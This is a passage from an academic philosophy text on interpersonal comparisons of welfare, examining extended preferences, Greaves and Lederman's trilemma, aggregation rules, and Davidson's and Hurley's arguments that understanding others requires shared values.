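A second argument for full coincidence, which Broome finds interwoven with the first in Harsanyi and also in Arrow, does not depend on causes.

1. If I had every one of Laurence's characteristics, nothing would remain of my own personality. So how good it would be for me to live in Laurence's conditions with his characteristics is simply how good it is for Laurence to live in them.
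2. The same is true of anyone else. So if being Laurence would be better for me than being Makena, it would be better for everyone.
3. One thing is better for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it.
4. So if I prefer being Laurence to being Makena, everyone does.

Broome accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The three steps lead to a contradiction if people's extended preferences differ. Suppose that the academic and the adviser each prefer their own life. By step 3, the academic's life would be better for him than hers, and the adviser's life would be better for her than his. By steps 1 and 2, how good a life would be does not depend on who is imagining it, so each life would be better than the other. A defender of the argument concludes that the two cannot really disagree, whereas Broome concludes that step 3 does not hold for extended preferences. He supports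 this by asking why anybody would believe step 3.

The preference-satisfaction theorist's reason is that satisfying preferences is what makes things good for people. When Makena chooses her dinner, it is at least plausible that meat is better for her just because she prefers it. But suppose the academic prefers being Makena with meat to being Laurence with fish. If his preference made the first life better for him, then by step 1 it would also make Makena better off than Laurence. His preference alone cannot make one of two strangers in a restaurant better off than the other. Preference theorists should find it particularly hard to accept that it could, since they think Laurence's welfare depends on what Laurence wants.

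The other possible reason is evidential: people tend to prefer what is better for them. This is no longer the preference-satisfaction theory. And because people make mistakes, it shows at most that rational and well-informed extended preferences coincide, as both Harsanyi and Arrow acknowledged. Broome finds even this implausible. The academic values opportunities to add to knowledge, and the adviser values an opulent way of life. Broome doubts that either is irrational or ill-informed. He also doubts that there is an objective fact about which life is better, because lives contain goods of different sorts and no scale completely ranks amounts of one sort against amounts of another.

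He suspects that people who accept the argument are implicitly assuming that the good of a life is the amount of one thing it contains, such as happiness. A hedonist does believe this, and so could insist that, unless the two lives are equally pleasant, either the academic or the adviser is mistaken. But a hedonist can compare the lives by how pleasant they are, without consulting anyone's extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman give another argument for full coincidence, on which rationality requires agreement, but they think its drawbacks are too serious and treat it as one part of a trilemma for the whole approach.

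### More content, but no more agreement

According to the empty-content objection, the fact that everyone has preferences does not show that everyone values the same thing. Harsanyi and Kolm respond by adding to the description of each alternative whatever makes people differ, and they expect agreement once nothing is left out. They do not look for something that all preferences are for. Rawls reports that Kolm himself called the operation tautological, since we can carry it out for any society. That should make us suspicious, because in the case of Maurice, transitivity ruled nothing out when anyone could make their preferences transitive by describing the options finely enough.

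What does follow from the causal argument is that any two people shaped by exactly the same causes would have the same extended preferences. If L is the psychological law that connects causes with rankings, then

i's ranking = L(φᵢ) for every person i.

Everyone's preferences follow the same causal law, but two people will have the same ranking only if the causes acting on them are the same or happen to have the same effect. Including the causes of the academic's values in the description of his life does not give the adviser those values.

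The extra detail also gives people more to disagree about. If we rule out ties, there are two ways to rank meat and fish, but 24 ways to rank the four extended alternatives. People may still agree about many extended alternatives. Presumably almost everyone would rather be a modern philosopher than a slave in ancient Rome, with all the tastes and history that go with each life. But we could discover such agreement only by looking at what people prefer, and it would not settle what to do about the academic and the adviser.

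In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) uses the failure of these arguments against what he calls ordinalism, the view that all information about people's well-being has to come from their preferences. Ordinalists who wanted to compare different people's well-being had hoped to do so through extended preferences. Broome argues that ordinalism is incompatible with such comparisons. Since he has no doubt that we can make them, he concludes that ordinalism is false.

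## Comparing welfare when extended preferences differ

The academic and the financial adviser would each rather have their own life, but they may well agree about many other lives. A preference theorist could therefore accept that people's extended preferences differ and still try to compare people's welfare by combining those preferences into a single ranking. Greaves and Lederman argue that anyone who does this must give up something preference theorists want to keep.

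### Three principles and a circle

As before, (w, i) is being person i in world w, and a ≻ᵢ b means that i prefers a to b. Let a ≻ b, without the subscript, mean that the person in a is better off than the person in b. The argument uses three principles:

- Own lives: one world is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it for herself. So (w, i) ≻ (z, i) exactly when (w, i) ≻ᵢ (z, i), and likewise for "at least as good".
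- Unanimity: if everyone prefers a to b, then a ≻ b.
- Acceptance: if i ranks (w, i) at least as high as (z, i), then everyone else does too.

The own-lives principle is the ordinary preference-satisfaction theory. Without unanimity, welfare could depend on preferences perversely, for example by always running opposite to what everyone wants. Unlike the other two, acceptance concerns only what people prefer. It requires Laurence to rank Makena's possible dinners, with her tastes included, the same way she does.

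The first two principles can conflict. Greaves and Lederman describe Olga, who values intellectual achievement above earnings, and Neil, who values earnings above intellectual achievement. Suppose that in world w Olga has a university post and Neil works at a bank. In world z Olga runs a research desk at another bank, and Neil has a well-paid chair in finance. Higher numbers mean more time for research or more pay:

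| | Research | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Olga in w | 3 | 1 |
| Olga in z | 2 | 4 |
| Neil in w | 1 | 3 |
| Neil in z | 4 | 2 |

Suppose also that everyone prefers more of both, and that people may care whose tastes they would have, but not enough to change their ranking. Then we can argue as follows.

1. Olga cares more about research, so she prefers w for herself. By the own-lives principle, (w, Olga) ≻ (z, Olga).
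2. Olga in z has more of both goods than Neil in w, so everyone would rather be Olga in z. By unanimity, (z, Olga) ≻ (w, Neil).
3. Neil cares more about pay, so he prefers w for himself. By the own-lives principle, (w, Neil) ≻ (z, Neil).
4. Neil in z has more of both goods than Olga in w. By unanimity, (z, Neil) ≻ (w, Olga).

Putting these together gives

(w, Olga) ≻ (z, Olga) ≻ (w, Neil) ≻ (z, Neil) ≻ (w, Olga).

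Olga is better off at the university than she would be at a bank. At a bank she would be better off than Neil is now, and Neil is better off now than he would be as a professor. But as a professor he would be better off than Olga is now, so Olga is better off than herself. Yet both people have transitive preferences over the four alternatives. Olga ranks them by research and Neil ranks them by pay.

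The circle arises because Olga would rather be Neil the professor than Neil the banker, although Neil would not. Acceptance rules this out by requiring Olga to rank Neil's two lives as he does. She then could not hold both of the preferences used in steps 2 and 4 without making her own ranking circular, and the same goes for Neil. So acceptance keeps the theory consistent, but in this example each of them has to stop preferring more of both goods to less in at least one case.

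### Whether Olga must accept Neil's ranking

Harsanyi made acceptance an axiom and defended it as the familiar idea of consumer sovereignty, that each person's interests depend on his own preferences and not on what somebody else thinks is good for him. Greaves and Lederman reply that this gives a preference theorist a reason to hope that acceptance is true, but is not evidence that it is. Respect for other people's choices doesn't require acceptance either. Quinn can agree that Petra should order whatever she likes in a restaurant, and still would rather be Petra eating fish than Petra eating meat, even though Petra has a taste for meat in both cases.

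The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968 that Quinn can experience Petra's alternatives only by transforming himself into her in imagination, so he must get the same "introspective utility" from them. Quinn does have to imagine her life accurately for his preference to be well informed, but two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react to it differently.

Olga is a counterexample to acceptance if she thinks little enough of a banker's values. She might prefer that, even if she had those values, she spend her life on scholarship and leave them frustrated. She can admit that frustration is bad in itself and still think scholarship outweighs it. She need not be mistaken about any facts or have inconsistent preferences, so ordinary requirements of information and rationality do not exclude her.

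### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman conclude that preference theorists who rely on extended preferences have three options.

They can keep the ordinary requirements and accept that there are people like Olga and Neil, but then they must reject one of the four comparisons in the circle. If they reject step 1 or step 3, they deny that Olga or Neil is better off with the job that he or she prefers after full reflection, and so abandon the preference-satisfaction theory. If they reject step 2 or step 4 instead, a preference shared by everybody, including Olga and Neil, is not enough to show who is better off, and it is hard to see how extended preferences could help when people disagree.

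Another option is to say that if a is at least as good as b, then every fully informed and rational person ranks a at least as high as b. A preference theorist can argue for this without assuming any other theory of the good. A fully informed person knows what everybody prefers and how preferences determine welfare, so she can work out who is better off. It would be irrational for her to believe that one life is at least as good as another but not rank it at least as high. Acceptance follows, because if Neil ranks w at least as high as z for himself, then by the own-lives principle w is at least as good for him, and so Olga must rank it at least as high for him too.

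The difficulty comes from the principle's converse. If two informed and rational people have opposite preferences between a and b, then neither life can be better, and they can't be equally good either. It may be reasonable to call the lives of an academic and a banker incomparable. But if even one person in a country thinks education is bad, a life with more education is no longer better than an otherwise similar life with less, at least when the lives belong to different people. The same is true of health, pleasure and achievement. In a population of any size, someone will probably disagree with the rest about almost every pair of lives, so hardly any comparisons between people will remain.

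The last option is to strengthen the requirement so that informed and rational preferences must match the facts about welfare exactly. These preferences would then coincide fully, because they would all match the same facts. When Neil and Olga each prefer their own life, Neil is irrational if Olga's life is better, Olga is irrational if Neil's is better, and both are irrational if neither life is better.

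This position is consistent, but Greaves and Lederman find it bizarre. What Robert would prefer if informed would depend on what Sarah would prefer if informed, even if he has no concern for her, so we could no longer work out each person's informed preferences first and then derive the facts about welfare. Many preference theorists also want idealisation to respect a person's fundamental values, but here it would often have to replace them. The theory also no longer explains anything, since one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational partly because they prefer the better life. Similarly, we could not explain why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational agent believes it, and then defining a rational agent as one with true beliefs about arithmetic.

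The requirement of agreement also doesn't specify what people must agree on. Olga and Neil would satisfy it if they both preferred the academic's life, or if they both preferred the banker's. On one standard interpretation of claims about what people would prefer, which life they would agree on depends on which world, among those where everyone agrees, is most like the actual one. Presumably that is the world where the smaller change in someone's preferences produces agreement, which seems a poor reason to think that one of them has the better life.

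### Looking for a rule

The preference theorist also needs a rule for combining many extended rankings into one. Greaves and Lederman's *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016) treats this problem separately. Adler had proposed that one life is at least as good as another if and only if everyone ranks it at least as high. This rule gives everyone a veto, so it leads to the same massive incomparability as before.

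One might hope to find a rule with fewer vetoes. Arrow's theorem does not immediately rule this out, because some of his conditions are too strong here. He required a complete collective ranking, which policymakers may need, but it is quite plausible that some pairs of lives are incomparable. He also required the rule to work for every combination of rankings, and some rankings of lives may be irrational. Greaves and Lederman drop the first requirement and weaken the second. They keep unanimity, transitivity (for "better than") and independence of irrelevant alternatives, on which only people's rankings of a and b affect how a compares with b. Their other two conditions are:

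- The rule treats people alike. It may give Annie's preferences extra weight when we compare Annie's own possible lives, but then it must do the same for Ben.
- There is a large set of lives about which rational people could disagree in any way. More exactly, any combination of rankings of any four of them is possible.

They prove that under any such rule everyone has a veto over every pair of lives in that set, so if even one person prefers a to b, b is not better than a. They call such a rule "spineless". The proof relies on Weymark's earlier result that, without the condition that the rule treats people alike, the other conditions imply that there is a group whose members settle any comparison on which they agree, and each of whom can block any comparison. Under Arrow's stronger conditions, the group has one member, the dictator. If the rule must treat people alike, the group cannot include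 only some people, so it includes everyone.

The rule has to determine how welfare would depend on preferences if people had different ones, so the problem depends on which combinations of rankings are possible, not on how much actual people agree. Adding information about lotteries does not help, just as it does not in Arrow's case. One could give up the transitivity of "better off than" and require only that it contain no cycles, but Greaves and Lederman suspect that most people would sooner give up the preference theory. They recommend giving up independence. In voting, a rule that violates independence encourages people to misreport their preferences, as Bob might do about the dog run. That concern does not arise here, because the question is how the facts about preferences determine the facts about welfare, and nobody casts a vote.

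The best-known rule of this kind is the Borda count, which gives points for positions in a ranking, as Ann, Bob and Cleo could have done for the garden. But if positions in a ranking are a good enough basis for comparing people, we could have used positions in their ordinary rankings, as normalisers do, without mentioning extended preferences. A more promising model is the Kemeny–Young rule. For each possible ranking, we count the pairs of lives on which it disagrees with each person's ranking, add up the counts, and choose the ranking with the lowest total.

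Suppose that nine people rank the lives of an artist (A), a banker (B) and a carpenter (C). Four of them rank the lives A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. The ranking A, B, C produces the fewest disagreements. Three people disagree with it about A and B, two about B and C, and five about A and C, for a total of ten. The next best ranking, B, C, A, has twelve. So the artist is better off than the carpenter, even though five of the nine would rather be the carpenter. If we left out the banker, the carpenter would be better off than the artist.

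Greaves and Lederman do not recommend this exact rule, since it ignores lotteries and so cannot supply unit comparisons. They suggest looking for a similar rule that works with utility functions, but admit that they have no concrete proposal. The example suggests another reason for caution, which is that whether an artist is better off than a carpenter should not seem to depend on what people think of bankers. Adler defends independence for roughly this reason. Arrow was concerned with social choices between outcomes, and for those we may well want to know more than how people rank the two outcomes. But if we only want to know which of two lives is better, it is hard to say what relevant information independence leaves out. Someone might answer that the number of lives a person ranks between two others indicates how strongly she prefers one of them, but this again relies on positions in a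 ranking.

### Adler: from preferences to judgements

On Adler's account, when Sue compares Cleopatra with Shakespeare, she judges which of them is better off. One life is at least as good as another if all suitably idealised judges rank it at least as high. This looks circular because it explains welfare in terms of judgements about welfare. Adler replies that the circularity is harmless, and compares welfare with colour. On a familiar philosophical account, an object is red if its surface makes it look red to normal observers, and this is informative even though "red" occurs in it twice. Adler's account also suggests a way to find out who is better off, which is to ask people who are well informed and thinking clearly.

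Greaves and Lederman doubt that being good is like this. Perhaps being cool is just being thought cool, but there must be more to a good life than people thinking it good. Adler could answer that idealised judges are harder to fool than the fashionable people who judge what is cool. Even so, when the judges compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare, they must have something in mind beyond which life Sue or anyone else prefers. A preference theorist who adopts this account therefore gives up on explaining welfare without relying on evaluative beliefs. Adler accepts this because he thinks every attempt at a value-free analysis of well-being has failed.

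Adler also thinks acceptance is optional. Someone who cares only about you may still believe that you undervalue your health, and prefer that you live less enjoyably and stay well. Without acceptance, his rule avoids the circle of Olga and Neil by omitting two of the comparisons. Everyone agrees that Olga in z is better off than Neil in w, and that Neil in z is better off than Olga in w. But if their judgements about each other match the preferences in our example, Neil thinks Olga would be better off at the bank, so it is no longer true that she is better off with the job she prefers. (She isn't worse off with it either, since Adler's rule never contradicts a person's own ranking.) With acceptance, Olga's ranking of her own lives is decisive again, but vetoes still remove most comparisons between different people. Adler thinks this may be the right result when idealised judges disagree,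 though he leaves the search for other rules to future research.

### Binmore: agreement as a product of history

The economist Ken Binmore offers a different way to reach agreement in "Naturalizing Harsanyi and Rawls", a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). He calls extended preferences "empathetic preferences", and follows Harsanyi in supposing that someone who empathises fully with Adam will rank Adam's alternatives exactly as Adam does. In other words, he assumes acceptance. People can then disagree only about the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's. If we set the worst and best outcomes for Adam and Eve at 0 and 1, an observer's empathetic utility function v has the form

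v(C, Adam) = U × u_Adam(C)

v(C, Eve) = 1 − V × (1 − u_Eve(C)),

where C is an outcome. A unit of Adam's utility is worth U to the observer and a unit of Eve's is worth V. Each observer may have a different U and V.

Harsanyi expected people to agree on these numbers if they forgot their empathetic preferences and had to form new ones from scratch. Binmore thinks this is like asking someone to pole vault without a pole, because people learn how to compare Adam with Eve from their culture. He believes we have empathetic preferences only because we need them to settle everyday questions of fairness, such as who should wash how many dishes. We settle these questions by asking, more or less consciously, what we would agree to if we didn't know which person we would be. Children copy the adults around them, and people tend to imitate those who do well out of such agreements. The process settles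 at an "empathy equilibrium", where nobody would gain by pretending to have different empathetic preferences. Binmore expects this to happen in the "medium run", which is long enough for empathetic preferences to change but too short for personal tastes to change. By then everyone in the group uses the same exchange rate.

The drawback of an empathy equilibrium is that Adam and Eve get exactly what they would have got by bargaining openly, with no thought of fairness. In Binmore's model, this outcome maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. The ratio of U to V is whatever makes the same outcome also maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Fairness makes a difference only in the short run. If an invention gives Adam and Eve new possibilities, they can use the old exchange rate to settle on one without a fight, until the rate adjusts to the new balance of power.

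So Binmore can explain why people who live together tend to make similar comparisons, but the agreement holds for a particular group at a particular time. Groups with different balances of power could settle on different exchange rates, and his theory gives no reason to call one of them correct. Binmore accepts this, since he set out to describe how people make comparisons, but a preference utilitarian needs to know how people ought to make them. Broome, in another chapter of the same book, points out that on Binmore's theory we will come to attribute stronger preferences to people with more bargaining power. If everybody prefers sunshine to rain, we will think that the powerful prefer it more, and a utilitarian who believed this would give them the largest share of whatever there was to distribute. Broome's main objection is that explaining how people came to hold a belief gives no grounds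 for holding it.

### Broome: whether utilitarianism can be based on preferences

In "Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?", Broome looks for the parts of utilitarianism that preferences can't support. One is the principle of adding people's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but reasonable people disagree about, for example, whether Scotland will leave the United Kingdom. Suppose that Ann is 90% sure it will and Bob is 90% sure it won't. They consider a bet that raises the winner's utility by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1.1. Each expects to gain 0.79, so both prefer to bet, and by Harsanyi's unanimity assumption the bet is better. Yet with equal weights, the sum of their utilities falls by 0.1 whether or not Scotland leaves. Broome concludes that the unanimity assumption fails for uncertain prospects, though it may still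 hold for complete histories of the world. A preference theorist therefore needs another basis for the principle of adding. Broome doesn't consider this a serious problem for preferencism, his name for the view, because it is mainly about what is good for each person.

Defining the quantity to be added is a bigger problem. Like Greaves, Broome is willing to measure the strength of a person's preferences within one life by the gambles that person would accept. He sees extended preferences as the only serious candidate for comparisons between lives, but people with different values, like the academic and the financial adviser, have different extended preferences.

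Broome poses a dilemma for the idea that better information would bring their preferences together. If there is no truth about whether the academic's life is better than the adviser's, two people could know everything that is true and still have different preferences. If there is a truth, and ideally informed people would agree because they knew it, then they would prefer the better life because it is better. Preferencism, on which a life is better because people prefer it, would then be false. Greaves and Lederman's last option was meant to avoid this dilemma by making the truth itself depend on ideal preferences, but for that reason it explains nothing.

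Broome concludes that preference utilitarianism fails and that comparing people's welfare requires another theory of the good. Greaves and Lederman are less sure. They also advise preference theorists to give up extended preferences, but they suggest either normalising ordinary preferences or treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such remarks are literally true, how strongly people want things could support level comparisons, and how much more they want one thing than another could support unit comparisons.

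This would directly deny premise 5a, and they note that hardly anyone has explored it. Defenders of this view could not identify the strength of a preference with a feeling. Broome prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and £119,950 to £119,900, but he doesn't have time to feel anything about most preferences like these.

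## Whether understanding others requires shared values

Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language and mind, thought it made no sense to ask someone whether they would rather be Makena or Laurence. If Makena wonders what she would prefer if she were Laurence, the answer could be what she prefers now or what he prefers, and we have no way to choose between them. But Davidson also noticed that people compare one another's interests all the time, and usually find it no harder than weighing their own conflicting interests. In 1986 he argued that we have a basis for these comparisons before we make any, because we cannot find out what someone prefers without relying on values we share with them.

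### A judge and two buyers

Davidson imagines a judge who owns a house that two people, call them Beth and Carl, want to buy. If the judge wants to take account of how much each wants the house, she seems to need three steps. She finds out what they prefer, compares the strength of their preferences, and decides whom to sell to.

Suppose the judge says that Beth wants the house more, because Beth would pay more for it and the two buyers have similar incomes and commitments, and sells to Beth for that reason. The comparison seems to add nothing to her decision, which rests on the value judgement that Beth's willingness to pay is a reason to sell to her. Davidson has a similar complaint about the zero–one rule. One society could adopt the rule as a fair way to treat people and another could reject it, so it does not tell us which buyer really wants the house more.

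Harsanyi, by contrast, thought that interpersonal comparisons were factual and that we should not posit hidden differences between people who seem alike. Davidson replied that behaviour is evidence for a state of mind only if the state helps to explain the behaviour. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a man will work for lower wages than another because he is stronger and minds the labour less. Each man's own preferences between work and pay explain what he does. Multiplying all of one man's utilities by ten would not change what we can explain or predict, so the men's behaviour is no evidence that their utilities are equal or that they differ.

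Bentham suggested using the smallest difference in value that a person can notice as a common unit, but this has the same weakness. The judge might discover how many noticeable steps Beth puts between getting the house and losing it. But nothing Beth does is evidence that her steps are the same size as Carl's.

Davidson argued that when the judge works out what Beth and Carl want, she already relates their values to her own. Comparisons may seem to have no basis if they are neither rules we choose nor hypotheses that explain anything, but he thought the mistake was to treat that first step as unproblematic.

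### Finding out what someone wants

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can see another person's preferences, so the judge has to interpret what Beth says and does.
2. Many combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings would fit anything Beth says and does.
3. To choose among them, the judge has to find Beth mostly consistent, mostly right about the world, and mostly attached to things worth wanting, all by the judge's own standards.
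4. This is a condition of interpreting Beth correctly, and not a guess about her that might turn out to be false.
5. So anyone to whom the judge can attribute particular preferences must share many of her values.

Philosophers call the requirement in step 3 the principle of charity. It is easiest to see with beliefs. If Beth says that some illness is incurable, the judge can take her to be talking about illness only if Beth has many true beliefs about what illnesses are. If dogs usually cause Beth to say "dog", the judge assumes that Beth means the same thing by the word as the judge does. And if Beth seemed to assert a flat contradiction, the judge would wonder whether she had misunderstood Beth's words. Beth can be wrong about many things, but only if she and the judge agree on enough else to make it clear what Beth is wrong about.

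Davidson extended this to desires because the same sentence can express what someone believes or what she desires. Beth can believe that the house has a garden, or hope that it does. If she seems to want a garden but has no interest in plants, shade, fresh air, privacy or anything else the judge could value in one, at some point it becomes more likely that she means something else by "garden". The judge can allow for unusual tastes, but Davidson thought disagreement about general principles was usually harder to make sense of than disagreement about particular things. He held that an interpreter must presume that similar causes lead to similar evaluations, although other considerations often override this presumption.

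Charity in this sense is not kindness. The judge may decide that Carl is greedy, but she must first make sense of most of what he wants. In a passage quoted in Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Davidson says that we need common ground with people in order to understand them, so we do not understand them first and find it afterwards. The judge's own central values supply this common ground. She did not choose them to settle who gets the house, and ideas of fairness play no special part in working out what the buyers want. Davidson therefore concluded that we can separate comparing people's interests from deciding what to do about them.

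### Apples, pears and eligible distinctions

Susan Hurley's related argument in *Natural Reasons* (1989) starts from the problem of how finely to describe what people want. Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, introduces it with a cricketer who hits the ball gently to a fielder and is out. She may have wanted to stay in and misjudged the shot, or wanted an early lunch. Decision theory requires only that her preferences be consistent with one another and fit what she does, and both explanations meet this requirement.

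Watching her for longer would not settle what she prefers. Hurley's example is someone who prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, and then takes a pear instead of an apple. These preferences may not be intransitive if the first apple was green and the second red, or if the first had leaves on it or came from a shop that also sold bananas. The same kind of distinction made the preferences of Maurice and the investor Herb transitive. Broome used such cases to ask which rankings are rational, while Hurley asked what makes it true that a person has one ranking and not another. If any distinction could figure in what people prefer, no choice would count against any ranking, and nobody would have determinate preferences.

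Hurley concluded that some distinctions must be more eligible than others to figure in preferences, and that values determine which ones. For example, someone may well prefer a long life unless she is in pain, because it is good to avoid pain. We should be much more reluctant to attribute to someone a preference for a long life if she was born on any day but Monday, and for a life that lasts an even number of weeks if she was born on a Monday.

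She also considered whether extended preferences could serve this purpose without any appeal to values. Her answer raises a further problem for Kolm. Hurley argues that putting everything that makes people differ into the alternatives leaves only "bare egos", and nothing about them settles which distinctions they care about. Suppose a bare ego ranks a happy life above a miserable one. It might be ranking lives by happiness, or by happiness on every day except the 2,011th. So even if all bare egos had the same ranking, nothing would determine which ranking it was.

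### The objection and its price

If Davidson and Hurley are right, the empty-content argument goes wrong at step 3, the claim that welfare subjects need have nothing in common except that each has a ranking. On their view, nobody could rank anything in particular without sharing values with others, so having preferences is not an empty capacity. The hermit who wants no duchy and takes no interest in his health would still have to want enough recognisable things, such as quiet or a dry place to sleep, for it to be true that he wants anything.

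This answers the objection, but a preference theorist may not like the answer because it makes preferences depend on values. Hurley accepted that what is valuable for a creature depends partly on its nature, including the choices it tends to make, but she did "deny that preferences are prior to and independent of values" (quoted by Beesley). Lillehammer likewise takes Davidson's view to rule out any analysis of value in terms of desire alone. So preferences get their shared content from values that the preference-satisfaction theory was supposed to explain. Philips meant something close to this in saying that we prefer things because they are good for us.

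The answer also depends on a contested theory of mind. Davidson's argument is about the preferences we can attribute to an agent. He would have denied that an agent could have preferences nobody could make out, because he thought our only idea of a preference is the one we use in interpreting people. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson challenge an influential version of this approach, which holds that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts could work out what any agent believes, wants and means.

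### How much we have to share

Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of mind for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement it guarantees. The safest examples of such agreement are rather formal. Any agent we can understand must care about consistency to some extent, and must usually act on its overall judgement of what is best. Davidson himself placed questions of justice and social welfare at some distance from these basic norms. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban may all be said to believe in justice, and they can understand one another well enough to know that they disagree about it.

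Davidson suggested at one point that people who disagree about values would agree if they knew all the facts. He argued that a dispute is genuine only if the parties share criteria that settle who is right, so if neither is ignorant or confused, they cannot really be disagreeing. Lillehammer thinks Davidson underestimates how unsettled the criteria are. Whether it is right to pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, which is itself an evaluative question. People can extend a concept to new cases in more than one reasonable way. They can also disagree about the criteria themselves, as they plainly do with "fair". Even if we said they then had two different concepts of fairness, they would still have to decide which one to act on.

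People who share a value can still be rivals. Lillehammer takes Davidson to require some agreement about outcomes as well as some parallel wants, in which each person wants the same kind of thing for themselves. But much of what makes people intelligible to one another is parallel wants. The judge finds Beth and Carl easy to understand because each wants somewhere pleasant to live, which also makes them rivals for the one house.

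Nor does charity single out any substantive value that everyone must have. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made famous the example of a person who wants a saucer of mud, for no further reason. Lillehammer argues that even this desire could be intelligible if the rest of the person's attitudes were ordinary enough. What charity requires is sufficient overlap, and overlap can come from different places. Suppose there are ten people and ten values, and each person lacks a different one. Everyone has nine of the values and any two people share eight, which should be plenty for them to understand each other. But no value belongs to all ten people. In the notation used earlier,

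∀i ∀j ∃x (V(i, x) and V(j, x)) does not entail ∃x ∀i V(i, x).

So step 5 could still be nearly true even if Davidson is right that welfare subjects must have more in common than step 3 allows. The fact that all agents have preferences would not show that they share any values beyond formal norms such as consistency.

### A common scale without a common strength

Adding up people's satisfactions also requires comparing the strengths of their preferences. Davidson thought that interpretation gave us a basis for doing this, even though rescaling one person's utilities would explain her behaviour just as well. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports Weintraub's 1998 objection that interpreting people does not enable us to compare the intensity of their preferences. It only forces us to assume that "agents' utilities straddle the same interval." If the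 judge gives Beth and Carl scales of the same length, she can calculate which of them wants the house more. But she has then assumed that neither of them wants things more strongly overall, which may be what she needed to find out.

Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that interpretation requires comparing the strengths of different people's preferences. He starts with Richard Jeffrey's example of a brother and sister who must choose between clam chowder and tomato soup. The boy loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. The girl is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to the chowder. They agree to have the chowder, apparently because he minds more than she does. The example suggests two platitudes about such comparisons, that they help people decide what to do when their preferences conflict and that they help explain how people behave.

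Rossi thinks neither platitude shows that there is a fact about who minds more. The children may sincerely believe that there is, and be mistaken. As for explanation, suppose two people behave exactly alike and each has a utility of 0.5 for some option on their own scale. We could say that they want it equally, say that they want it unequally, or say nothing about how their wants compare. All three theories explain the same behaviour. The first is simpler than the second because it does not posit a hidden difference, but the third arguably assumes less than either. The boy pushes the tomato soup away because he dislikes it so much more than the other things he could eat, and how his dislike compares with his sister's feelings makes no difference to what he does.

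Rossi considers two arguments that charity implies comparable strengths of preference. The first is that we could not explain behaviour without them. But an interpreter only has to suppose that some of Beth's preferences are stronger than others of hers, as is true of the interpreter's own. The second is that people could not reach agreement without comparable strengths. Rossi replies that the children need only share the belief that their preferences are comparable. Charity implies that most of the beliefs people share are true, but beliefs of one particular kind could still be false.

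If there is no fact for the children to discover, they must be doing something else when they settle on chowder. They may be putting their preferences on one scale because that leads to a fair result, which was roughly Jeffrey's view. They may be judging that the boy has the better reason for his preference. Or they may be following a rule for dividing concessions that requires no comparison, while believing they have made one.

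Rossi is more optimistic in a later paper, *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2011). He still thinks that Davidson's original argument fails, but says that a more modest version can give us justified beliefs about how strongly different people want things, if we accept an "internal" account of what justifies a belief. Gandjour explains that this version relies on a principle of similarity, that people in the same circumstances would form the same preferences. We have to assume something like this to interpret anyone, so we may also rely on it to compare people.

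But Beth and Carl are in different circumstances, and Gandjour argues that Rossi's account then lets us compare only ratios. We might learn that Beth wants the house twice as much as the flat she would otherwise rent, and that Carl wants it three times as much as his. Tripling all of Carl's utilities would triple his gain from getting the house but leave both ratios unchanged, so a utilitarian judge who knew only the ratios would still not know whom to sell to.

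### Two people who choose alike

Perhaps an interpreter who paid more attention to what it is reasonable to want could also determine the strengths of desires. Williams examines such a theory in *Affect, desire and interpretation* and finds that it produces comparisons, but the wrong ones.

Williams begins with a simpler theory, on which someone's beliefs and desires are whatever would make sense of their choices. Since we can shift one person's utilities up or down without changing anyone else's, the theory doesn't settle who wants something more. Williams considers this a defect. He thinks there are facts about how people's desires compare, and he constructs cases to test whether a theory gets them right.

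In the first case, Ann hates walking and hates running a little less. Ann* loves walking and loves running even more. Over a week, Ann's mood worsens until she hates almost everything about as much as running and walking, while Ann* comes to love almost everything. By Friday they rank all outcomes the same way. Offered a run or an evening of television, both choose the run, Ann because she hates it less and Ann* because she enjoys it more. They still differ in a few choices, such as what to say if someone asks whether they like television less than they used to.

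To remove that difference, Williams adds Bob and Bob*, who have been this way from the beginning and whose lives are otherwise as similar as possible. (They are not the Bob who shares a garden.) Their utilities might be:

| | Running | Television | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Bob* | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Bob*'s utilities are all 10 higher than Bob's, so the two men make the same choices and accept the same gambles. Yet Bob finds everything bad and Bob* finds everything good. If strengths of desire are comparable at all, Bob* wants to go running more than Bob does. The zero–one rule doesn't capture this difference, since it assigns both men 1 for running, ⅔ for television and 0 for work. If interpretation forces a common interval on everyone, as Weintraub said, it won't capture the difference either.

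Williams had previously defended a richer theory, in the tradition of Davidson, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most rational in light of their evidence. Being rational includes wanting things to a reasonable degree, which restricts the scale. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would be absurd if that difference mattered to him as much as the difference between sitting in a warm room and being tortured to death. But Bob and Bob* have had the same sensory experiences and make the same choices, so the same desires seem reasonable for both. The theory therefore implies that they want to go running equally, which is false. Davidson's presumption that similar causes lead to similar evaluations would tend to have the same result. An interpreter who uses shared values to set the scale will attribute similar strengths of desire to people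 who make similar choices.

### Letting feelings set the scale

Bob and Bob* differ in how things feel to them. Williams uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, and treats it as something added to a sensation or a belief. Two people can have the same sensation from a hot chilli, but only one of them may enjoy it. Valence also guides behaviour without any decision, as when someone who has resolved to save the rest of a chocolate bar absent-mindedly eats another piece. Williams proposes that an interpretation must make sense of the valence of people's beliefs as well as their choices.

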